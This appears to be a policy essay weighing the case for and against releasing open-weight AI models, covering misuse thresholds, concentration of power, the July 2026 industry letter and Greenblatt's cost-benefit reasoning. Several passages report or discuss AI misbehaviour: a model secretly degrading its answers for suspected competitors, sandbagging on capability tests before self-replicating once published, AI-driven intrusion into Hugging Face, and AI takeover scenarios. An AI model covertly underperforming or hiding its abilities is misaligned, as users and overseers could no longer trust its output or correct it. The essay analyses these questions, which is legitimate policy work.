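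Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, "leaving most of the world without access to them". They consider this a natural consequence of careful risk management and possibly the safest course. Other restraints on the companies and governments that keep access would then be even more important.

### Restraining companies and governments at home

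Chip controls don't restrain an American company or the American government, and they could strengthen both by weakening Chinese competitors. Amodei accepts part of this in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wants democracies to become predominant in AI so that they can contain autocracies, and he compares democracies' AI weapons to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. Among those who might misuse AI to seize power, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, democratic governments second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth.

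He would forbid governments outright from conducting domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because democracies may need them for defence. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. His June essay is more specific. It proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, giving courts or a legal panel a way to switch such weapons off, and ending the government's practice of buying personal data in bulk for surveillance.

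He recommends close public scrutiny of AI companies and says ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate. Companies could promise not to build or stockpile military hardware privately, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda in their own favour. He also wants them to divide power internally more than most firms do, and gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example.

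Amodei discusses economic power separately. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of US output, which Amodei equates to $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had already passed that with roughly $700 billion when the essay appeared. Amodei can imagine AI and chip companies worth about $30 trillion and personal fortunes in the trillions. He fears that citizens would then lose their political influence, because democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for their work. He proposes progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and philanthropy. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

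These ideas are sensible, but most are weaker than the tools Amodei offers against China and misuse. A government can refuse an export licence or block a release, but a company can break a promise not to manipulate the public, and a tax on its profits leaves it in control of the model. Several of these ideas would also require governments to pass laws that restrict themselves. Amodei complains that legislation takes years while AI advances in months, and this is at least as serious a problem for these ideas as for safety tests.

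His own analysis also seems to support giving citizens access to powerful AI. He says people can defend themselves against AI-driven drones, hacking and propaganda only with comparably powerful AI. He adds that even if several countries balance one another, each could still repress its own citizens, because the citizens won't have such AI.

In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei agreed that AI naturally concentrates power and that open weights help somewhat, but called them "nowhere near a sufficient solution" because the advantage shifts to whoever has the most chips. He puts more faith in fair institutions, comparing them to courts, which protect weak people better than a mob does. His argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks open weights are enough, but it doesn't show that open weights would add little to courts and laws, which might work better if citizens, journalists and opposition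 parties had capable models.

One of his June proposals would give citizens such access without open weights. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to use AI at least as capable as the government's. A hosted model could satisfy this, but the government might be able to cut off its opponent's model, as it did with Anthropic's models that June. A downloaded model would avoid that problem but might be less capable.

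### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic sells hosted models, and critics say its safety proposals would help the company by holding back its competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the firms they are meant to control. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts.

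Amodei replied to Baker in his August post that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and the federal testing it favours would be stricter for the most advanced models. Amodei also backs limits on how fast the best models advance that would leave competitors free to catch up, and says this would hurt the leading laboratories' business. Sacks wasn't persuaded, and wrote afterwards that a testing agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. Kahn reports that Sacks thinks the most advanced AI is "too powerful to centralize" and describes Amodei as believing it is too powerful to distribute.

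Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, is sympathetic to much of Amodei's thinking but notes that Amodei has a large financial stake in the outcome. He adds that start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the cost of compliance, and that rules favouring established firms could worsen the concentration of power that Amodei fears. Kahn, a journalist, is less worried, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its many rules for them. He accepts that big chains probably find compliance easier. His comparison understates the problem a little, since far fewer firms can afford to train a leading AI model than to open a restaurant.

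Outsiders can't easily judge Amodei's motives, but they can work out whom his proposals would affect. Anthropic would benefit commercially from chip controls that slow Chinese developers and from action against companies that copy its models through distillation. Mandatory tests would burden Anthropic too, but they could be harder on a company that publishes weights. If a model did badly, that company couldn't rely on filters and customer checks and might have to withhold it. Exemptions protect such a company only while its models are well behind the frontier. Amodei supports testing open models as they approach it, which is also when they become serious competition for Anthropic.

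## The case that withholding weights over misuse concentrates power

Many supporters of open weights agree that a published model could help an attacker. But they object that a rule to prevent this also affects who controls the most capable AI, and that rule-makers rarely estimate that effect. The best-known statement of this view is an industry letter from July 2026, which is mainly about competition between companies. Individual writers have gone further and asked who should have the authority to grant or refuse access to AI at all.

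### The July 2026 letter

Microsoft organised the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which appeared on July 24, a week after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and during the debate over restricting Chinese models. As Shepard noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026), the letter appeals to American competitiveness and doesn't mention China or Moonshot.

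The letter's economic argument is that start-ups, universities and public bodies can save money by building on a published model instead of training their own, and by using the most expensive models only for the hardest problems. According to the letter, this should increase competition among model developers and in chips, cloud services and applications. Customers who hold the weights can also keep their data private, adapt the model to their work, and keep what they have built if they change supplier.

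Its security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. An incident that month supports this. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused for security reasons. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), it then used open models that it could run itself. A host could also solve this by relaxing its filters for verified security teams, but a team under attack may not have time to apply. Open models also help attackers. CyberScoop reports experts' warnings that low-level criminals who have so far lacked the skill for serious attacks would be among those who benefit most.

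The letter also argues that when people depend on a few closed models, a breach or hidden fault in one could affect everyone who relies on it. More people can examine an open model and find its faults, as they do with open-source software. Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, finds the comparison weak. Nobody can read billions of numerical weights line by line, the way a programmer can read source code. Outsiders can test an open model more thoroughly than a hosted one, but that doesn't make it safe.

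The letter asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It doesn't mention biological weapons, the area where Amodei thinks wide access favours attackers most. It also doesn't discuss whether a model could ever be too dangerous to publish. A company could therefore sign it and still withhold weights under its own misuse threshold.

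### Who signed and what they stand to gain

The first 25 signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing, and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, described these three as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. But OpenAI signed within a day. Google and the chipmaker AMD had signed by July 26, when ITHome's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) put the total at 50. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had not signed by then but had by August 2, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235. Microsoft closed the list at more than 270. Anthropic never signed, and Amodei published his own position three days after the letter appeared.

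Many signers would profit from open weights. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. 吕 (2026) writes in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open models, partly to make its hardware the industry standard. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, but it also rents out computers that run open models, which protects it from depending on one developer. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fund start-ups that can't afford to train large models. They also led the creation of the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that also signed, so three of the first 25 signers represent the same interest.

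OpenAI and Google mostly sell access to closed models, so their signatures are harder to explain by commercial interest. But signing required little of them, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

Open weights could weaken the leading model developers and still leave customers dependent on a few very large companies. If good models became cheap and interchangeable, more of the profit would go to the companies that sell chips and cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all signed, control most of the world's AI computing capacity.

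### Who decides who gets access

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the signatory companies Databricks and Perplexity, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the safety debate has focused on stopping bad actors and neglected the question of who ends up with the technology's power. He accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons. His example of the neglected problem is a policy that Anthropic introduced in June 2026 and reversed after criticism. Under the policy, when someone seemed to be using the company's newest model to train a competing AI system, the model could give worse answers without telling the user. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company assumed it had the right to make such a decision. He considers many leaders of these companies thoughtful, but doesn't think their good intentions amount to a system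 of governance.

*The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs*, by the security engineer Niels Provos (2026), describes how the policy worked. The model, Fable 5, had visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but its safeguards against its use in developing leading language models were hidden. These could change the user's prompt or the model's internal processing to make the model less effective. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Within days, Anthropic replaced them with a visible switch to another model.

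Provos compares the hidden version to a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) that secretly produces faulty results when a customer is building a rival compiler. An engineer who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether the prompt, a bug or the policy had caused it. Provos therefore kept Fable 5 away from any code where hidden sabotage would matter, though he had no evidence that the safeguard had ever affected his work.

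The hidden safeguards covered AI research, the capability most likely to widen a developer's lead. A company can sell most of a model's abilities while holding back the ones its competitors need, but only if it keeps the weights private.

Provos objects more broadly that a host can change a model's price, refusals, built-in values or availability while the customer's software stays the same. Third parties can also interfere. He cites press reports that the US order against Fable 5 followed a call from Amazon's chief executive, who gave officials an internal report on how Amazon's researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Provos recommends running products on downloaded models and using hosted ones for work that can tolerate interruptions, such as testing. Downloading a model protects customers from losing it but doesn't help them keep up with better ones, because a saved copy doesn't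 improve unless someone trains it further.

Governments may also take over decisions about access. In July 2026 CNBC reported that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which republished CNBC's story. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, warns that government control of access leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and Washington with little say.

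Konwinski favors openness, but not regardless of the consequences. He proposes a research commons with its own computing power, leading models, and public and charitable funding, so that scientists could work on the best AI without joining a private company. He admits it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. A commons could spread expertise even if some weights stayed private, but somebody would then have to decide which researchers to admit.

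### From a misuse threshold to a private advantage

These concerns fit into a longer argument about thresholds:

1. Developers stop publishing weights when their models reach a misuse threshold.
2. Hosted models keep improving beyond that level.
3. The companies and governments that control those models gain a growing advantage over everyone else.
4. Nobody weighed this cost when setting the threshold.

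Ben Brooks, former head of public policy at Stability AI, comes closest to making the whole argument in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He offers evidence that caution already holds open models back. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it trailed the best closed models, and released the stronger GPT-5 two days later. Meta delayed its largest open model and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep its most capable ones private. But both companies also had commercial reasons to keep their best models private. If they would have done so anyway, misuse thresholds did not cause the concentration that followed.

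Brooks's stronger point is that the same law can burden an open developer much more than a closed one, even if legislators intended to treat them equally. A company that hosts its model can control who uses it, so it can more easily comply with licensing rules, export controls and liability rules for misuse.

The essays mostly assume that hosted models will keep improving, and recent progress gives little reason to doubt it. Whether their lead over open models grows depends on how many developers stop releasing weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead and have been for several years. If every open developer stopped at today's level and hosted models kept improving, the lead would grow to 18 months after one year and 30 after two. If even one leading Chinese developer continued, the lead might stay near six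 months, and American thresholds would then mainly affect which country's models people downloaded.

The least developed part of the argument is how a technical lead becomes power. Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a few companies. Renting still gives them the tools, but the host gains power if it can set the terms, refuse competitors or keep its best systems for itself. Anthropic's hidden safeguards show that a company can withhold help from competitors, but neither Brooks nor Konwinski estimates how long a lead would have to last before competitors could no longer catch up.

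The criticism that nobody considered the downsides of withholding weights is fair for most of the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's five criteria, for example, cover only the harm a capability could cause. Google's framework is a partial exception because it allows the benefits of publishing weights to count against the risks. The criticism is less fair to the US government, which considered competition alongside misuse two years before the letter.

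### The 2024 review and US policy since

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a review of powerful models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the following July. The report covered competition and research as well as public safety, social harms and international rivalry. It assessed marginal benefits as well as marginal risks, counting a benefit only if open weights provided more of it than closed models and older technology did, and if future releases would add to what was already public.

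NTIA thought the market for advanced models might tend toward monopoly. Because models cost far more to train than to copy, a successful company can keep improving its product and drive out competitors. Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the proposed budget for a national AI research resource was $2.6 billion over six years.

But NTIA doubted that open weights would change the top of this market much, because so few organisations had the necessary computing power. It expected more competition among companies that build products using the models. It also warned that open weights could create a "perception of more competition" while a few companies still controlled most of the chips and skilled people.

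NTIA couldn't determine whether the risks of open weights exceeded the benefits. It recommended that the government monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them, but keep the option to restrict them later. It proposed tracking, among other things, the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and in open ones. That lag measures both how much time society has to prepare for a dangerous capability and how long the closed models' private owners have it to themselves.

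The review considered market power but offered no way to compare a loss of competition with a biological attack. It also noted an opposing argument about power, that restricting weights could stop rival countries from gaining a strategic advantage in AI research.

Under President Trump, the government has tested hosted models more closely than open ones. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 called for voluntary government evaluation of advanced models and did not authorise compulsory licensing. Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies in August. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) reports that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*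 (2026) adds that open models might face review later if their capabilities jump. The government had still not published the framework in October, when Conner asked which models it covered in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

The exemption is odd as a measure against misuse, because it covers open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released. It helps their developers avoid federal delays but doesn't change companies' own thresholds. Ramkumar describes the aim as making AI safe without slowing innovation, which is a different goal from limiting anyone's power.

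### Computing power, competition and mass casualties

Running an open model can require a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them in memory takes 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, and serving many users takes far more. Moonshot, the model's developer, stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions in July because it was short of computing power, Yicai reported.

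This shortage limits peaceful users more than some attackers. A commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that getting instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory errors takes very little computing power. A terrorist could get most of what he wanted from a published model, while a small country trying to match a company's thousands of AI researchers would still need a data centre.

More competition also wouldn't necessarily prevent a seizure of power. Ten companies selling similar models would keep prices down, but they might all sell to a government that was replacing its soldiers and officials with AI. People who worry about concentrated power don't always favour immediate release, either. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats power grabs by AI systems inside influential institutions as a greater worry than rogue open models. Its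 author would still prefer open models to stay a year or two behind the best ones, so that the world could prepare.

A benefit to competition doesn't outweigh the risk of a mass-casualty attack either. To justify releasing a particular model despite that risk, supporters of open weights would need to show that withholding it would make a comparably terrible outcome, such as permanent dictatorship, substantially more likely. The letter's evidence about prices and choice of suppliers can't establish that.

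In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that withholding weights gains at most a few months, because open models follow closely behind closed ones. Making the delay last would require governments to license models and control what people publish, which would itself concentrate power. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen other defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find security flaws. This is a good argument for preparing during the delay, but a few months could still matter if those defences weren't ready.

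Supporters of open weights also have a selfish reason to accept some limits. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a single major misuse could turn the public against open models and end openness altogether.

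## The case for drawing the line at automated AI research

Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) argues that releasing open models that help amateurs make biological weapons would probably do more good than harm, because it would reduce larger risks later. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, holds this view even though he expects releasing such models to cause about 100,000 deaths a year. He would draw the line at models that can do much more, such as speeding up AI research.

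Greenblatt wrote the post in June 2025, soon after Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4. Other companies seemed likely to have equally dangerous models already or to build them soon. He thought there was perhaps a 35 percent chance that OpenAI's o3 would exceed OpenAI's own threshold if testers drew out its full abilities.

### Expected deaths and their cost

Greenblatt compares a world in which these models are open with one in which developers only host them, with good safeguards. Most of the extra deaths in his estimate come from a small added chance of a pandemic. He puts the toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year (30 million × 0.001), so his total of 100,000 needs a further assumption.

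If the average pandemic killed 30 million people, the yearly chance would have to rise by 0.33 percentage points, much more than 0.1, to add about 100,000 expected deaths a year. A smaller rise would be enough if the average toll were higher. Greenblatt says pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the expected total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten such pandemics kill 30 million people and the tenth kills 300 million. The average is then 57 million, and a rise of 0.175 points adds about 100,000 expected deaths a year.

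Vasco Grilo, commenting on Greenblatt's post, estimated from death rates since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics kill an average of 2.36 million people a year at today's population. Another 100,000 deaths a year would increase that by about 4 percent. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal estimates based on expert surveys, but didn't think they were public yet.

The figure depends heavily on how many terrorists would try. One commenter pointed out that people have thought of plenty of cheap ways to cause mass destruction and that terrorists rarely use them. Greenblatt answered that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities this low. He also worries that a widely reported attack would inspire others, as mass shootings do. A more hopeful prediction, from Astral Codex Ten, is that the first AI-assisted attacks will be small and will frighten governments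 into acting. Both could happen, but a ban would come too late for weights people had already downloaded.

To compare these deaths with economic benefits, Greenblatt values a life at $1 million to $10 million, which includes some of the wider damage a pandemic does. At 100,000 deaths a year, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, or roughly 0.1 to 1 percent of world output. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to add as much beyond what the same model contributes as a hosted service, and Greenblatt doubts that it would. With 30,000 deaths, the cost falls to between $30 billion and $300 billion, which is still a lot for open access to add over hosted access.

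### The larger risk on the other side

Greenblatt thinks there is roughly a 30 percent chance that AI systems will eventually take control from humans. He puts expected deaths from AI, through takeover and other causes, at perhaps 20 percent of humanity. Open weights could reduce this danger by helping safety researchers outside the AI companies. These researchers could fine-tune models freely, study versions that don't refuse requests and examine how the models work internally. Open weights could also make the public more aware of how capable and risky AI has become.

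He doesn't calculate how large these benefits must be, but his figures are enough to do so. Twenty percent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, and 100,000 is about 0.006 percent of that. A year of open releases would therefore save more lives than it took if it reduced the later expected deaths by more than that percentage. Someone who expects AI to kill only 0.1 percent of humanity would have to believe that the releases reduced those deaths by more than about 1.2 percent, which is much harder to believe.

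The same arithmetic could count against release. Open weights might help outside researchers make AI more capable, and with so much at stake, even a tiny resulting increase in the later risk would outweigh everything else. Greenblatt acknowledges this downside and judges that the net effect is probably good, but he says he hasn't fully justified that judgement, and his whole conclusion depends on it. The benefit of release would also be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to hosted models.

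He calls these releases "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, so he wouldn't campaign for them. But he thinks people who mainly fear an AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them either, because they would be starting a draining political fight over releases that probably help their cause. By campaigning he means things like lobbying, writing op-eds and organising AI companies' employees. He doesn't object to people giving their opinion.

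Greenblatt would hold companies to the safety policies they already have, but if a company is still writing its policy, he wouldn't press it to include a ban on such releases. He also thinks a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. An impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, would be a better judge.

Some precautions seem to him clearly worth taking. Developers could remove virology data from training, which he guesses might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three, though a determined attacker could put the data back by fine-tuning. Better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. If filtering and screening each halved the expected deaths, the number would fall from 100,000 to 25,000.

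### Where the judgement changes

Greenblatt thinks open releases will probably become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power) 1.5 times as fast. He would also draw the line at *autonomous replication and adaptation*, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. He thinks models that greatly speed up research into new biological weapons would probably be too dangerous to publish as well, though he is less certain about these than about models that speed up AI research.

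A model could reach the 1.5-times line long before it could replace a company's researchers. In April 2026 Greenblatt published a formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If a company's employees work *L* times as fast and it has *C* times as much computing power for experiments, then:

algorithmic speedup = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

With computing power unchanged, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 requires employees to work about 2.1 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.33 times as fast (2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3). Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of overall progress, would require employees to work 5.3 times as fast. The exponents in these calculations are uncertain, and within the range Greenblatt finds plausible,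 his threshold of 1.5 could require employees to work anywhere from 1.8 to 3.9 times as fast.

His post barely explains why research ability should reverse the judgement. Astral Codex Ten gives a likely reason in a footnote: people who download today's models can use them but not improve on them. If a model could do the research itself, anyone with the weights and enough chips could start to become a leading developer. More groups would then race towards systems that nobody knows how to control. Greenblatt separately objects to releases that reveal important new training methods, for a similar reason.

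Even above this line, he isn't sure campaigning against open weights would be worthwhile. He expects most large companies and governments to stop publishing such models on their own, although a company could still profit from giving a model away if that helped it sell something else.

### Loss of control and concentrated power

Someone might withhold a model that can do AI research because they fear losing control of AI or what other people would do with it. Greenblatt is mainly concerned with loss of control. Concentration of power is part of his argument only because he thinks public awareness would make it harder for a group of people to use AI to carry out a coup.

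If loss of control is the main danger, withholding the weights makes sense because fewer groups can then build dangerous systems. But if the main danger is a human monopoly, automated research is about the worst point at which to start withholding them, because it is the capability a monopolist would most want to keep. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ryan Greenblatt said he expected full automation of AI research to produce perhaps four or five years of progress in one year. A competitor six months behind would then trail by two or more years of progress at today's pace. He added that AI that excelled at designing chips, factories and robots could transform the world even if it was bad at politics.

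Publishing the weights would narrow such a lead without closing it. Suppose the leading company has ten times a competitor's computing power for experiments, and a private model that makes its staff four times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, its algorithms would improve about six times as fast as the competitor's (4^0.55 × 10^0.45). If the competitor could use the same model equally well, the ratio would fall to 2.8. This estimate compares two companies using a formula meant for changes within one, and it overstates the benefit of openness because the competitor could run fewer copies of the model.

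The 1.5-times line doesn't follow from a concern about power alone. Someone who thought a monopoly much more likely than an AI takeover could reasonably want research-capable models published while several developers were still close together. They would have to accept that hostile governments would get the models too, and that a faster race would leave less time to make AI controllable. They would also have to take loss of control seriously, because an AI takeover would itself be an extreme concentration of power. But if developers had mostly solved the problem of controlling AI, much of the case for the line would disappear. Greenblatt says he might then favour publishing highly capable models, depending on the danger from biological weapons.

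Public awareness would also help less once developers started withholding the weights of models that reached the line. People would know what the last open models could do, but a company or government planning a coup could use a much better private model.

Greenblatt has since supported other ways to limit the power of AI companies. In the interview, he agreed that they are taking a partly illegitimate kind of control over people's AI, and said he would prefer models that represent their users much as a lawyer represents a client. Such models would protect customers, but they wouldn't stop a company from using a stronger model internally.

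He also co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal for managing the arrival of superintelligence, with five others, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The plan would ban open weights but aims to limit insiders' advantage in other ways. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, welcomes its efforts to give outsiders AI as capable as insiders have. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the plan, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that AI projects would also publish nearly everything about how they train their models.

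This seems to conflict with Greenblatt's earlier worry about releases that reveal new methods, but Plan A assumes a deal with China to slow AI development, so shared methods would do less to speed up a race. A defender of Plan A, replying to criticism on LessWrong, wrote that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban.

### Objections to the argument

Greenblatt's case depends partly on outside safety research, but a commenter objected that this research rarely uses the largest open models. Researchers mostly chose models with 8 or 32 billion parameters over DeepSeek's full-sized V3 and R1, so developers could preserve most of the benefit by publishing only small models. Small models would also take longer to become dangerous, and removing biology data from them would cost less. A reply said that researchers do use models with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to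 somewhat larger ones.

The objection has some merit. Greenblatt's own list of posts for 2026 includes a study of Qwen3-32B, a model of the size the commenter had in mind. But small models would probably do less to show the public what AI can do, which is the other half of the benefit Greenblatt describes.

A more serious problem for the later line is that a model might hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly in its developer's tests, a behaviour called sandbagging, and then copy itself across the internet once published. The commenter who raised this thought a dangerous model could do it easily because current tests are so poor. Greenblatt expects companies to stop in time, but they can't rely on doing so if they don't know how capable their model is. A careful developer would therefore have to stop some way below the line, giving up part of the period in which Greenblatt favours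 openness.

Some people would oppose early releases to set a precedent for the more dangerous ones that follow. Greenblatt thinks this would mean big fights over a demand that campaigners don't really believe in, for a small and doubtful gain. A commenter argued that people who warn early will have more credibility if something goes wrong. But people could give warnings without a campaign, and Greenblatt is happy for them to make predictions or call a release unacceptably dangerous.

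Another commenter feared that a wave of bioterrorism would make governments more reactive just when AI required good decisions. If so, the attacks could also raise the risk of takeover, so the 100,000 deaths couldn't be treated as a separate harm to weigh against a reduction in that risk. The same commenter noted that North Korea probably can't train a leading model from scratch but might be able to fine-tune one. Even a release below the research line could therefore help a hostile state as well as amateurs.

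### What the rule implies for late 2026

The rule treats a new open model very differently depending on whether it has passed only the bioweapons line or the research line too. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt thought that by April 2026 the best models without safeguards probably gave serious help to would-be bioterrorists who lacked expertise but were very good at using AI. He doubted that the safeguarded models then available to the public had more than doubled the risk of bioterrorism. Open models have improved since. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported in July that they had done surprisingly well when RAND, a research organisation, tested AI agents on biology tasks. The best open models of late 2026 may well be past the bioweapons line.

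Open models are probably close to the research line too. In April, Greenblatt guessed that AI made Anthropic's employees about 1.55 times as fast, which by his formula makes algorithmic progress 1.27 times as fast. Hosted models then improved quickly, and METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Suppose the best hosted models made algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in July. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that month that open models were perhaps three to five months behind them, and Astral Codex Ten estimated about six. Open models would then reach the line between October 2026 and January 2027.

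Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in late July, already had some of the relevant skills. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the model wrote a compiler for AI chips that matched or beat standard tools on the benchmarks Moonshot used, and designed a chip in a 48-hour run without human help. Clark notes that Moonshot didn't mention using any of this work to train K3, so these results aren't evidence that the model had sped up the company's research.

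On these dates, Greenblatt's rule would have allowed K3's release but might rule out its successor's. If hosted models reached the bioweapons line in mid-2025 and the research line in mid-2026, the rule gives open models only about a year longer than a bioweapons threshold would. A developer applying the rule would have to consider how much the model could speed up research at a better-equipped company as well as at its own. Moonshot, with little computing power to spare, might see only a small speedup from a model that would speed up a competitor with more chips by a factor well above 1.5.

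## Proposals to withhold or share models because of the power they confer

Greenblatt would stop open releases once models can automate research, mainly because he fears losing control of AI. Other writers and governments focus on the power a model gives its holder, and they disagree about whether that power is a reason to withhold the model or share it, depending largely on whose power they fear. Officials who fear a rival country want to keep models from it, while people who fear a coup at home want several independent bodies to have AI as good as the plotters'.

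### Bostrom on monopoly and racing

In 2017, most leading AI laboratories still published much of their research. That year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* what would happen if they published even more. By openness he mostly meant sharing source code, algorithms and ideas, rather than trained weights. He considered how it would affect two long-term problems: making advanced AI do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

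Openness makes it less likely that one developer monopolises AI, because developers who all have the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, which makes it harder for any of them to gain a large lead. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom quotes him as saying that the best defence against misuse is to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

But a closer race makes it harder to be careful. If making a finished system safe takes six extra months, a developer a year ahead of its competitors can do the work and stay in front, but one two months ahead would lose its lead. The same applies to a safety method that makes the system much slower. The more developers are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards. Bostrom also doubts that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, since systems built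 from the same published code could share the same flaw.

Bostrom expects that openness can help a small group seize control if computing power is plentiful and only one last idea is missing. When developers work in secret, each has to make every discovery itself, so a large team's advantage grows faster than its size. When they share ideas, a team's chance of finding the last one is roughly proportional to its size. For example, if a secretive team's chance of winning rose with the square of its size, a team of 1,000 would be 10,000 times as likely to win as a team of 10, but only 100 times as likely if everyone shared ideas. If computing power is the scarce resource, openness instead favours governments and companies that are already rich.

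Bostrom reached no overall verdict on publishing code and research, and he named no capability at which publication should stop. But he favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals, and he wanted outsiders to be able to supervise a project's plans. His argument applies only partly to published weights. Publishing weights weakens a monopoly on using AI but probably speeds up the race less than publishing methods would, at least until models can do AI research themselves.

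### Keeping weights from rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, deals with state power and misuse separately. If a state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage its projects, much as nuclear powers deter one another. The strategy is largely about power, but it proposes withholding model weights to prevent misuse. This second policy, nonproliferation, is meant to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue groups. Governments would track advanced chips, protect weights from theft and make developers build in safeguards, while the major powers would keep their own models.

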